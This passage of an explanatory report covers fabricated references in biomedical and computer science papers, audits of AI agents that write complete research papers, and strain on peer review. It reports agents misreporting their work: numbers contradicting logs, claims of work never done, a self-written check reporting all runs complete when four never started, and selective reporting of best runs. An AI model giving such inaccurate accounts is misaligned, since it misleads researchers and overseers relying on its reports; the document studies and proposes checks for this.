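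Existing checks removed only a minority of the non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation, which does not include a systematic check of reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. Some of the references that remained may be real works missing from the databases, since the method cannot classify a single reference with certainty.

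### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. It covered 2.47 million papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team checked references that carried an identifier, which should lead to a record of the cited work. Software compared each reference with that record and, if they disagreed, searched four databases for the reference's title. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained the title, and otherwise as a real work with the wrong identifier.

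The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. In one paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, many of them credited to real urologists.

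Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to be affected, perhaps partly because their longer reference lists provide more opportunities for error. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the work.

### Why the two audits disagree

Rates per paper and rates per reference are easy to confuse. Suppose a share r of all references do not exist and they are scattered at random. The share of papers with n references that contain at least one is then

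1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 0.1% and each paper has 50 references, about 5% of papers contain at least one non-existent reference, or fewer if these references cluster in the same papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that usually fewer than 1% of references at leading computer science conferences were hallucinated, yet about 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two. Its count includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists, which Zhao and colleagues did not count.

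The Lancet audit's figure of 1 in 277 is a rate per paper, so it is not comparable with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, which is a rate per reference. The audit found 4,046 references to nonexistent works among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000, compared with about 1 in 370 in the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. The Lancet total includes 2023, when such references were rare, whereas the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is for August 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At the audit's average of 39 checked references per paper, about 1 in 7,700 references was fabricated. The two rates still differ by a factor of about 20.

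The exclusion of some references could explain most of the rest. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the Lancet audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A non-existent work has no identifier, so the audit could find a reference to one only if a person or software had attached another work's identifier. Most references to non-existent works are therefore likely to be among those excluded. If nearly all of them were, the overall rate of 0.27% would require only about 1.2% of the excluded references to cite non-existent works, which is quite plausible.

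Title matching may make the estimate by Zhao and colleagues too high. Subtracting the earlier error rate corrects for ordinary errors only if they have stayed equally common. If authors now cite more works that databases have not yet indexed, some of the excess references are real.

The team behind the Lancet audit also did not measure its recall, the share of non-existent references that it catches. The audit's precision was 91%, so about 370 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter reporting the audit lacked considerable detail about its methods.

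Smaller audits with manual checks produced estimates between the two. İlter confirmed 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in recent arXiv surveys of language models, or 0.14%. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million at leading computer science conferences from 2020 to 2025, or about 1 in 3,000. Neither audit covers biomedicine, but the Lancet total is still almost certainly a large undercount. The 0.27% figure is probably closer to the truth for 2025, though it could be several times too high.

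### Whether language models are the cause

Neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes as other possible causes of the rise. They found, for example, 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references among them. (A paper mill may of course use a language model too.)

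Non-existent references also predate ChatGPT. A paper at USENIX Security 2022 cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference, but Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings and found no such paper.

The rise in references to nonexistent works only loosely matches the timing of language models. Topaz and colleagues argue that papers written with the models' help should have appeared from mid-2024, since publication takes 100 to 200 days from submission. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by that reasoning the first such papers should have appeared in 2023. Zhao and colleagues explain the delay better, noting that the steep rise followed the spread of AI search and research assistants that supply references as well as wording.

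More direct evidence comes from arXiv, where fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had higher rates of non-existent references (correlation 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the errors, because careless authors may both use AI more and check references less. Language models are still the most plausible main cause, because they are known to produce this kind of error and none of the other possible causes changed as much.

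### Automated checks and their false alarms

Automated reference checkers extract the reference list from a paper, split each entry into authors, title and other parts, search for the work in several databases and flag any entry without a close match. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about $0.04 per paper.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which did not exist or had other faults, such as the wrong authors.

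| Checker | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Hallucinator did better in a larger test by its developers, Stringhini and Blackburn, on 50 NeurIPS papers known to contain non-existent references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and manual checks confirmed 107. Of the 65 false alarms, 32 came from misreading the PDFs, 23 from differences in how databases list authors, and 10 from works missing from the databases.

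That is a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%. Almost all references in ordinary papers are real, so most flags would be false alarms. If 0.27% of 10,000 references did not exist, a checker with the same false-alarm rate would flag at most 27 non-existent works and about 260 real ones. Some conferences now reject papers over non-existent references, so someone has to look at every flag before acting on it. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, a cautious manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to review 2,530.

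The first version of İlter's study shows how badly an unchecked audit can go wrong. In January 2026 it reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. After a reader's question, İlter checked the authors' source files and found that the software had joined web addresses to valid identifiers and mistaken pieces of tables for references. The corrected rate was 0.14%. None of the 939 citations the software had flagged was fabricated, and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers from which it had extracted no references at all.

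General-purpose chatbots do not check references reliably. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models with web search to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that models such as GPT-5.2 caught many forgeries but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations. CiteAudit, a system of five agents built for the task, was 97.2% accurate.

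Chimeric references are hard to detect from a single clue. Two of those İlter found carried the correct identifier of the real work they distorted, so a checker that looked only at identifiers would have approved them. Comparing authors can also fail, because an altered title can prevent a search from finding the real work.

### Real references that do not support the claim

None of the checks above would catch a reference to a real work that does not support the sentence citing it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones.

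The available figures support that view, at least for text straight from a model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that could read their sources. The linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with web search. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. In the same study, 50% to 90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported. That range is higher because a response counts as not fully supported if even one of its statements lacks support.

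Small models can do worse. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a research agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model left about 42% of its cited claims unsupported in its best setting. That result is weak evidence about leading systems, and the other figures come from systems that are more than a year old. These tests also measured raw output, before any author had checked it. The large audits of published papers did not measure unsupported claims, so they provide no comparable rate for the literature. People also miscite real papers, which makes it harder to tell how much AI has added to the problem.

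One reason for these errors is that citing a source and using it are separate operations in a model. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the inside of a model that retrieves documents and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model took the claim from the cited paper.

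As tools improve, the main kind of citation error may become citing real works that don't support the claim. Stringhini and Blackburn acknowledge that authors, or their AI agents, could run Hallucinator before submission and remove every reference it flags. They would still welcome that, because readers can at least check a claim against a real reference.

Software may be able to do some of the comparing. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent checks whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The researchers planted errors by pointing citations at the wrong papers, for instance citing a paper on one method of handling mislabelled data to support a claim about a different method. The agent caught every planted error in three runs and raised no false alarms on the untouched citations. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to find than planted ones,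 particularly when a paper supports most but not all of a claim.

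## Papers produced entirely by AI agents

Anyone can look up a paper's references, but readers rarely see the AI agent's files, which hold the only record of its experimental results. Several research teams examined such files in 2026. Agents can now write complete and well-presented papers, but these papers often misdescribe the work behind them.

### From idea to manuscript

Automated research systems usually work in stages, and each stage starts from the files the previous one produced. Most of the systems tested so far do computational research, often on AI itself, because an agent can run these experiments without a laboratory.

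The agent first reads papers and proposes an idea, which may not be new or may work less well than it sounds. It then plans the experiments. A weak baseline (the existing method that the new one has to beat) or a single easy dataset limits what the paper can establish, even if the later steps go well. Next, the agent writes and runs the code. It may skip planned runs, change the method to get the program working, or stop too soon. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models tend to try a long task in a single pass and declare it complete after a shallow attempt.

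Finally, the agent writes the paper, often from notes and summaries instead of the raw output. It can report a number from the wrong run, or describe the planned method even though the code does something else.

Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *ScientistOne* that a misread result can spread through a whole paper, which then looks coherent because every section repeats the mistake. Checking the paper for internal inconsistencies would not reveal the error.

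### The AI Scientist and its successors

The best-known early system is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced in 2024. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe two versions. The first starts from a human-written program that reproduces a known experiment, and carries out its plan in a fixed order. The later version writes its own starting program, then searches a tree of experiments by trying several variants, keeping the best one and branching out from it. The last stage runs ablations, which remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributes.

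With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the later version's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People often cite the paper as the first AI-written one to pass peer review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the team had selected the most promising outputs at each stage. The other two papers did not score high enough for acceptance, and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

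Later systems mostly kept this sequence of stages but added more literature searches, experiments and checks between stages. Extra experiments can create a new source of error, because the writing model has more numbers to choose from. Meng and colleagues ran the tree-search version of the AI Scientist on a set of optimisation problems and re-ran the programs it submitted. In 7 of 12 papers, the reported score did not match the re-run score. In four of the seven, the writing model had taken a score from a different stage of the search. One paper reported 25.39, a real score from an ablation, although the submitted program scored 22.79. At least one of the other mistakes made the result look worse than it was.

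### 166 papers at $1,120 each

The largest public test of automated research so far used the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma. Tang and colleagues gave it nine broad topics in AI and ran it for 417 hours with 160 graphics processors. It wrote 166 papers on 67 narrower topics, at a cost of about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper.

FARS has checks at every stage. One agent accepts or rejects proposals, another compares the plan for each experiment with the proposal, and ordinary software confirms that the expected output files exist. Before drafting, an agent links each central claim to the experiments that support it, and the system later compares the numbers in the draft with those in the output files. Any errors in the finished papers therefore got past several checks.

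Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers through an open call and selected 88 of the 583 applicants. In March and April 2026, 55 of the 88 wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output, which they could see. They scored the papers on ICLR's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 is the mark for acceptance.

The mean rating was 3.17. Only 17.7% of the reviews gave a 6, and none gave more. On separate four-point scales, the papers scored highest for presentation (2.46 on average), followed by soundness (2.15) and contribution (2.00). Contribution correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation). The most common complaint, in 92.9% of reviews, was about the experiments, which often covered too few datasets or settings to support the conclusion.

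Reviewers recorded a formal integrity problem in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers. Many more reviews described a similar fault without treating it as a violation. The table shows how a language model sorted the reviewers' comments. A review can appear in more than one row.

| Failure type | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or confounded experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
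| Internal inconsistency | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Vague, overconfident or formulaic writing | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Results that contradict the logs or have no traceable source | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Non-existent references, or real ones that do not support the claim | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
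| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

Formal flags appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0 and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. That may be true, but a reviewer who finds an invented result will give the paper a low rating for it, which would produce the same pattern.

The study is weak evidence of how many of the papers deserved publication. Sixteen papers averaged a 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers. No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6. If each reviewer independently had a 17.7% chance of giving a 6, a paper with one reviewer would have a 17.7% chance of averaging 6, and a paper with three reviewers would have a 0.6% chance.

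The study has other limits. The developers ran it themselves, the reviewers were volunteers who chose which papers to review, and about three quarters of the reviews involved some help from a language model. The reviewing rules were lenient in not penalising short papers or negative results. Most importantly, the reviewers did not judge any human-written papers under the same rules. A search through the code and logs of ordinary conference papers would also turn up an unknown number of problems.

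Analemma put all the papers on its website and submitted three of them to arXiv after a short human check of facts, citations and consistency with the files. A reviewer had flagged an integrity problem in one of the three.

### Human and automated ratings

Tang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer rated the FARS papers higher than people did. Its mean rating was 5.00, compared with 3.23 when they averaged the human ratings paper by paper. The same AI reviewer gave a set of papers from the 2024 AI Scientist a mean of 2.29. The higher mean for the FARS papers suggests that automated research has improved, although the two sets covered different topics and the reviewer is itself a language model.

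In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between automated and human review. They turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, into short research specifications and had six automated systems write papers from them. An automated review process accepted 10 of the 37 papers it considered. Three people then reviewed each of the ten, and the average ratings for every system fell between borderline reject and reject. Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of these human reviews.

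Overall human and automated ratings correlated at only 0.29. This is weak evidence that the two disagree about quality in general, because it rests on ten papers and people never saw the 27 that the automated process rejected. Leaving out papers with low automated scores tends to weaken a correlation. Even within the ten, human and automated scores agreed well on soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84). The systems ran mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old.

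CycleResearcher only writes text and runs no experiments, yet human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims least often for its papers, in 33% of reviews. Some of the specifications came from position papers that needed no experiments. But any experimental results in a CycleResearcher paper are invented, and a reader who has the manuscript but not the files may not be able to tell.

### Newer agents on open problems

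*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. Ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, on subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit. For each one, they received the original paper, its code and data, the list of conditions and internet access.

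Another AI agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, graded the 135 papers against detailed checklists. Only 21 passed every item on the integrity checklist, which includes whether the numbers match the logs. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. No papers passed from the other six agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and three models with downloadable weights. No paper met all the scientists' conditions.

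The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Many of the faults were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. A single fault of this kind was enough to fail a paper, so the count of 21 passes makes the agents look worse than an average score would. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 98% of all integrity items. But strict grading does not explain the results of the six weakest agents, because none of their papers passed even 90% of the items.

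Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 working sessions to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but took the list of experiments from the first program. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

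In 34 sessions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and continued without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded that its new method did worse than the existing one on all three materials in one test, then made that result the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped pursuing its assigned goal, but an openly reported negative result does not harm the scientific record.

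Because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best performer, its ranking needs to be checked by another judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the papers from OpenAI's agents the cleanest, followed by those from Anthropic's agents and then those from the downloadable models. The pass rate of 21 in 135 therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, but OpenAI's agents would probably still lead under a different one.

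Both companies' newest models did better than their earlier ones. None of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 passed, while four by Opus 5.5 did. The number of passing papers by OpenAI's models rose from six to 11 between the two versions tested. Agents can evidently learn to report their work more accurately, but doing work that satisfies a scientist remains much harder for them.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

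People often call these failures fabrication, meaning that the agent reported a number it never produced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish this from misattribution, in which the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. A fabricated number is a reason to distrust the whole paper, whereas misattribution may require only better record-keeping.

Two members of the team checked numbers from a sample of the *Into the Unknown* papers against the agents' files. Of the 211 numbers given as results, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared elsewhere in the files but referred to something else. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind.

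The mistakes are often easy to understand. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different test. Elsewhere, the result of a single run was presented as the average of three.

An automated check that searches the agent's files for each number in the paper misses many such errors, because a number can appear in the files but measure something other than what the paper claims. In the invented blood pressure trial, suppose the files record a fall of 8.04 points on the high dose and 3.12 on the low dose, but the paper reports that the low dose lowered blood pressure by 8.04 points. The search finds 8.04 in the files and accepts the false claim. In the team's samples, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

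A wrong number in a paper can also match a value in the agent's files by coincidence, because the files can contain thousands of values and many numbers in a paper have only two or three digits. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

This result also weakens the team's main finding. A number that an agent made up would probably have appeared somewhere in the files by chance, so the annotators could have counted it as misplaced rather than invented. This seems to have happened in at least one of their examples, where the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Mistakes such as swapping the baseline and the new method are much harder to explain by chance, so misattribution is clearly common. But the true share of invented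 numbers could be well above one in five.

### Tracing a number to its source

A provenance check asks whether a number comes from the result that the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that works without a language model. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry:

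score = shared words / (√(all distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's passage))

Suppose a passage contains 16 relevant words and an entry's label contains 10. If they share four words, they have 22 distinct words between them and the score is 4 / (√22 × √16), or about 0.21. If they share only one, the score is 1 / (√25 × √16), or 0.05. The check requires a score of at least 0.12.

In the last step, the program repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for a reported 0.8749. If one of these decoys scores as well as the reported number, the match could be a coincidence, and the program does not certify the claim.

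One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained the value 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a method. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the program rightly did not certify the result.

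The program certified 85 numbers in the samples, of which 78 (92%) had a proper source. It can make mistakes when two labels are nearly the same. In the blood pressure example, the entries for the two doses might differ by a single word, so the false claim could pass.

The program's larger drawback is that it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. Most of the rest are also correct, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A version of Claude Opus 5.5 that saw the same evidence recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. When both methods accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

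Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. It certified 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the AI judge had rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge looked at only a few important numbers in each paper, and Claude may have reported those correctly but reported the others less carefully, though the team has not confirmed this.

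Even a perfect provenance check would miss selective reporting, because the reported number is real and comes from the right experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe *InnovationEval*, an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which agents ran many almost identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the true average, even if the new method does nothing.

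### Building a paper from its evidence

The source of a claim is easier to record while an agent is working than to reconstruct afterwards. ScientistOne, a Google system, starts with an outline that links every factual claim to a log line, a score, a reference or a test result. Software confirms that the linked items exist, and a second agent looks for exaggeration and contradictions. The system then writes the paper from this outline and checks the claims again, because rewording can change their meaning.

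Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five optimisation problems from computer engineering. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote 15 papers.

| System | Reported score confirmed | Method matches the code | Non-existent references |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
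| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

The same language model produced very different error rates in different systems, so system design matters a great deal. The two systems whose references all existed took them from database searches, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory. AutoResearchClaw's method descriptions matched its code least well because its writing agent had no information about how the final program worked. One of its papers described a fast scheduling method with a special way of encoding conflicts, but the program contained no such method. The reported score was within about 3% of the correct one, so checking the score alone would have revealed little.

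The comparison probably favours ScientistOne, since its developers designed the audit and had to adapt the other systems to problems they were not built for. The AI Scientist's low score for matching the code is partly due to that adaptation.

Some false claims contain no number to trace. Meng and colleagues describe a paper that claimed "sub-millisecond latency" although its own results table showed 7.9 milliseconds. The table may be accurate, so a program that traces only digits would miss the error. ScientistOne's final check is meant to catch such contradictions, but it does not reliably catch vaguer praise such as "near-optimal". It also missed a paper that described a simple routing program as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the program never called one.

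ScientistOne's check on numbers can also miss errors. It compares each number with the log line that the writing model tagged as its source, and it accepted 627 of 639 numbers. If the model tags a line from the wrong experiment, the two numbers will still agree.

An agent's task is easier when people have already done the experiments. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested its system on existing results. The system recalculates each number from the raw data whenever an agent edits the text. Two people checked 618 numbers in five finished papers and found one error, in a paper written by an ordinary single agent. But the single agent's other 357 numbers were correct, so the system's checks explain little of the accuracy, and the small, tidy set of results probably helped more.

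The remaining errors in these papers were overgeneralisations. One abstract by Scientist Crew contained the claim that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. The system's checker had approved the sentence because it was linked to a true claim about logistic regression. Nguyen and Bagci then added rules that made the checker list what each study had not tested. With these rules, it caught four of the five overgeneralisations that people had found, up from three, but Nguyen and Bagci had written the rules after seeing those five sentences.

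## What moderators and peer reviewers let through

Moderators and peer reviewers usually see only the finished manuscript, so they have less evidence than the people who checked AI agents' papers against the underlying files. They also receive far more manuscripts than they did before ChatGPT, and language models now write a substantial share of the text.

### Estimating the share of AI-written text

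Researchers can only estimate the share of papers written by AI, because a finished text carries no reliable record of who wrote it. They base their estimates on changes in vocabulary across thousands of papers. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025), a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found that words such as "delves" and "underscores" became much more common after ChatGPT's release.

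One common method treats a collection of papers as a mixture of human and AI-written text. If α is the AI-written share, then for any word

frequency in all papers = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

If a word appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones, and it now appears in 3% of all abstracts, then α, the share written by AI, is 20%. In practice, researchers combine many words and find the α that best fits all of them. They don't need to determine whether any particular paper is AI-written.

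Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) applied a method of this kind to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that language models had written or modified up to 22% of the text in computer science, but no more than 9% in mathematics and in the Nature group of journals.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, extended the estimates to 2025. They compared the titles and abstracts of arXiv review papers, in which they included surveys and position papers, with those of all other arXiv papers. They used both Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies each text separately, and a mixture estimate based on adjectives. The table gives their results for computer science.

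| Method and type of paper | AI-written in 2023 | AI-written in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture estimate, reviews | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Mixture estimate, other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram, reviews | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Pangram, other papers | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The mixture estimates include a correction for false alarms. When Elazar and Antoniak tried the method on papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, it attributed 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the other papers to AI. They adjusted for this with a standard formula from epidemiology:

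true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

If the method attributed 40% of reviews to AI and missed none, the corrected share would be (0.40 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 31%. Pangram produced no false positives on the older papers, so its figures needed no correction.

Both methods show a trend in the same direction, but their estimates for 2025 reviews differ by 15 percentage points. Part of the gap may be chance, since the Pangram sample contained only a few hundred reviews across all three years.

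An AI-written abstract also doesn't mean that the whole paper is AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 58% of them again. Judged by full text, 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers in 2025 were AI-written. Even these papers may report human research, because the detectors cannot distinguish a paper written by a model from an author's draft reworded by one.

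### A rule aimed at review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review and position papers only after peer review. It gave the volume of AI-written reviews as a reason but published no figures. Elazar and Antoniak's results support the premise that reviews are more likely to be AI-written. But reviews are also much rarer than other papers. By their estimate, authors posted 4,783 AI-written reviews in computer science in 2025 and 26,801 other AI-written papers, almost six times as many. (Their totals of about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers imply somewhat higher counts, but a similar ratio.)

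Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. It does leave most AI-written papers in their data untouched. The rule could still be worthwhile if AI-written reviews are worse on average than other AI-written papers. That is plausible, because a research paper with an AI-written abstract may report a real experiment, while a generated review may contain nothing but generated text. The study did not measure quality, and it covered only papers that arXiv had posted, so we can't tell from it how many reviews moderators were already rejecting.

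The rule affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of arXiv's Computers and Society category but only 2.4% of its computer vision category. Authors can still post these papers once they have passed peer review, so Elazar and Antoniak overstate the effect when they warn that half of the first category "would be censored".

### Papers that are correct but empty

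A paper can be free of factual errors and still contain nothing worth knowing. Reviewers have to read it to find that out, so it takes them about as long to review as a good paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 ICLR conference received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or 3.9 reviews per paper. If a review takes three hours, rejecting one empty paper takes about 12 hours of experts' time, which may be more than the author spent writing it with an AI agent.

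Public health research provides a well-documented example. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines questionnaires, laboratory tests and physical examinations of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes many papers that use NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition, even though such conditions usually call for an analysis of several factors together. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) adds that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

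The data in these papers are real, and the calculations may be right. The problem is how the authors may have found the result. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains that a group can correlate the survey's hundreds of variables with each other, without any hypothesis, and write up whatever is statistically significant. If the group tests 20 factors against 10 conditions and none of them are related, about 10 of the 200 pairs will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the group can write a paper about each one.

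Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. But a reviewer who receives one of the ten papers sees only one test and has no reason to apply the correction. Suchak and colleagues point out that the single-factor design avoids the correction altogether. A paper with accurate numbers and real references can therefore still report a relationship that doesn't exist.

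This practice predates language models, and a formulaic paper is not proof that a model wrote it. But language models make such papers easier to produce, and they seem to raise scientific output in general. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in December 2025, analysed 2.1 million preprints. It dated each author's adoption of AI from their first manuscript with statistical signs of AI use, then compared their later output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted it. Adoption was associated with a 23.7% to 89.3% increase in output, depending on the field and the author's background.

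Some of that increase may have other causes. A researcher entering a productive period has more papers in which the method could detect AI, and may also have more reason to seek help with writing. Even the smallest estimated increase would add a good deal to reviewers' work if it applied across science.

### Good prose as a sign of good work

Editors and reviewers have long used the quality of a paper's writing as a rough guide to the quality of its research. To test whether this still works, Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each manuscript's language and checked whether the manuscript later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

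Kusumegi and colleagues infer that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Reviewers may instead recognise such language and mark it down regardless of the quality of the research. Either way, polished prose has become a poorer guide to merit. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would hurt unknown researchers, including those who use AI because English is not their first language.

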